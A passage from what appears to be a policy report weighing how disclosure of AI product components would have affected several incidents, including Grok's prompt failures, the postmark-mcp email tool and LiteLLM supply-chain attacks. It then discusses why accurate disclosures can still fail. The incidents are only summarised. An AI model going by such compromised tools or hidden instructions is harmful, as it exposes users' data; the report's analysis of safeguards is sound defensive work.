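| Grok, July 2025 | No difference | No difference | Possibly prevented | Possibly prevented, otherwise shortened |
| AlienChat | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
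| ChatGPT's model switching | No difference | No difference | No difference | Confusion prevented |
| Claude Code | No difference | No difference | Possibly shortened | Shortened |
| postmark-mcp | No difference | Shortened | Possibly shortened | Shortened |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No difference | Shortened | No difference | Shortened |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No difference | Shortened | No difference | Shortened |

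A bare list of components helps in the three supply-chain attacks, but only once someone has identified the malware. The October attacker was trying stolen credentials within hours, so an operator would have needed a list that software could search automatically.

System-level tests help more when the product's behaviour is the problem. Testing Llama-3-8B with Wikipedia switched on would have revealed its 9.2% rate of unsafe answers before launch. Testing Grok's July update with extremist posts might have exposed the old instructions. For postmark-mcp, a test would have helped only if it recorded outgoing email.

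xAI needed a live check of the prompt to catch Grok's failure in May. Such a check could have raised an alarm within minutes, long before a public disclosure would have been useful.

In ChatGPT's case, users would have learned in advance from the router fields that OpenAI might override their choice of model, and a label on each answer would have shown when it did, though they might still have disliked the switching.

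The benefit of disclosure is less certain in the Claude Code case. A notice on 4 March would have told users about the lower reasoning effort. But even Anthropic took weeks to trace the complaints, so more disclosure might not have helped anyone find the caching fault faster.

The developers of AlienChat had already skipped a security assessment and registration, so they would probably have ignored a disclosure rule or given false answers. A truthful disclosure could have helped investigators, but the developers had little reason to make one.

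The table favours full disclosure for two reasons. The full disclosure's fields were written in response to these nine cases, so a good fit is expected. Dutta and Moharir's perfect score for AgentRiskBOM has the same weakness. The cases also all concern parts outside the model, which makes model-only disclosure look useless. It would look much better if the comparison included dangerous abilities of the models themselves.

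Model-only disclosure also takes the least work overall, because a few companies can document models that thousands of products use. A bare list takes more work, but operators can generate much of it automatically. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that a list is not enough without tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

Mandatory tests without a component list would give the public the most direct evidence of how a product behaves, but once the insurer changed its prompt, outsiders could not tell whether the published result still applied. For products that can spend money, alter records or send personal data, both the list and the tests seem worth paying for. For an assistant that only searches a public guide, a short list and a basic test may be enough.

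### Why accurate disclosures can still fail

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in rules that require companies to disclose their training data, which result in a specification gap, an enforcement gap and an impact gap. Each gap could also affect component disclosures.

A disclosure rule has a specification gap when the information it requires cannot achieve the rule's purpose. California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information, but people still cannot find out from this whether a model used their own data. Similarly, a rule meant to protect insurance customers from leaks would fail if it required the email tool's name but not the addresses it can send to. Legislators should start with the question a reader needs to answer, then choose the fields needed to answer it.

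The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what authorities check. US food labels are a discouraging example. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the agencies responsible for food labels later stopped verifying them with random samples. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

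AB 2013 has a similar weakness because it does not name an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect California to rely on its unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They contrast this with the EU AI Act, where fines for breaking transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An honest disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits, so some may decide it is safer to disclose too little.

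A component rule would need a named agency with enough technical staff to compare a random sample of disclosures with the running products. Penalties should be higher for false or missing entries than for an honest "unknown". Otherwise, the insurer would have a reason to invent a version number for its email service.

The impact gap remains if accurate information does not change anyone's decisions. US home loans can involve 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers. Few of the insurer's customers would read 32 fields about a claims assistant. Shen and colleagues recommend standardizing the format and supporting journalists, researchers and non-profit groups that can interpret the details for everyone else.

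Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. After a US law required sesame on allergen labels, reports suggested that more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from listing too much than too little. A tool supplier could likewise declare every possible permission to avoid a penalty for missing one. Customers could counter this by refusing permissions that a tool does not need, and live checks could show which ones it uses.

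Buyers also need alternatives. If every suitable assistant uses the same few models, a disclosure about the model may not change what the insurer buys. Disclosures about permissions, filters and storage periods may have more effect, because the insurer can ask for different settings without replacing the model.

Small firms would find the rule hardest to follow. A company with ten employees might not be able to afford the 40 days of testing in the insurer's example. It could copy entries for purchased parts from its suppliers' disclosures, much as AgentRiskBOM lets companies refer to existing lists. It would have to write the entries for its own prompt, documents and permissions itself, but a product with few permissions would need fewer tests.

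Receiving disclosures costs money too. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers cannot exploit about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components. A small firm that investigated each one by hand would waste most of that work, so suppliers should also state which vulnerabilities attackers can exploit in their product.

Friedman and Leiserson propose a cheaper starting point, in which companies keep an internal inventory and answer customers' questions about it. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. Friedman and Leiserson's model contract would extend that requirement to models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services. A small firm would not have to publish most of the details, but customers would have to trust that the inventory existed and was accurate, unless the contract let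 them or an outside auditor inspect it.
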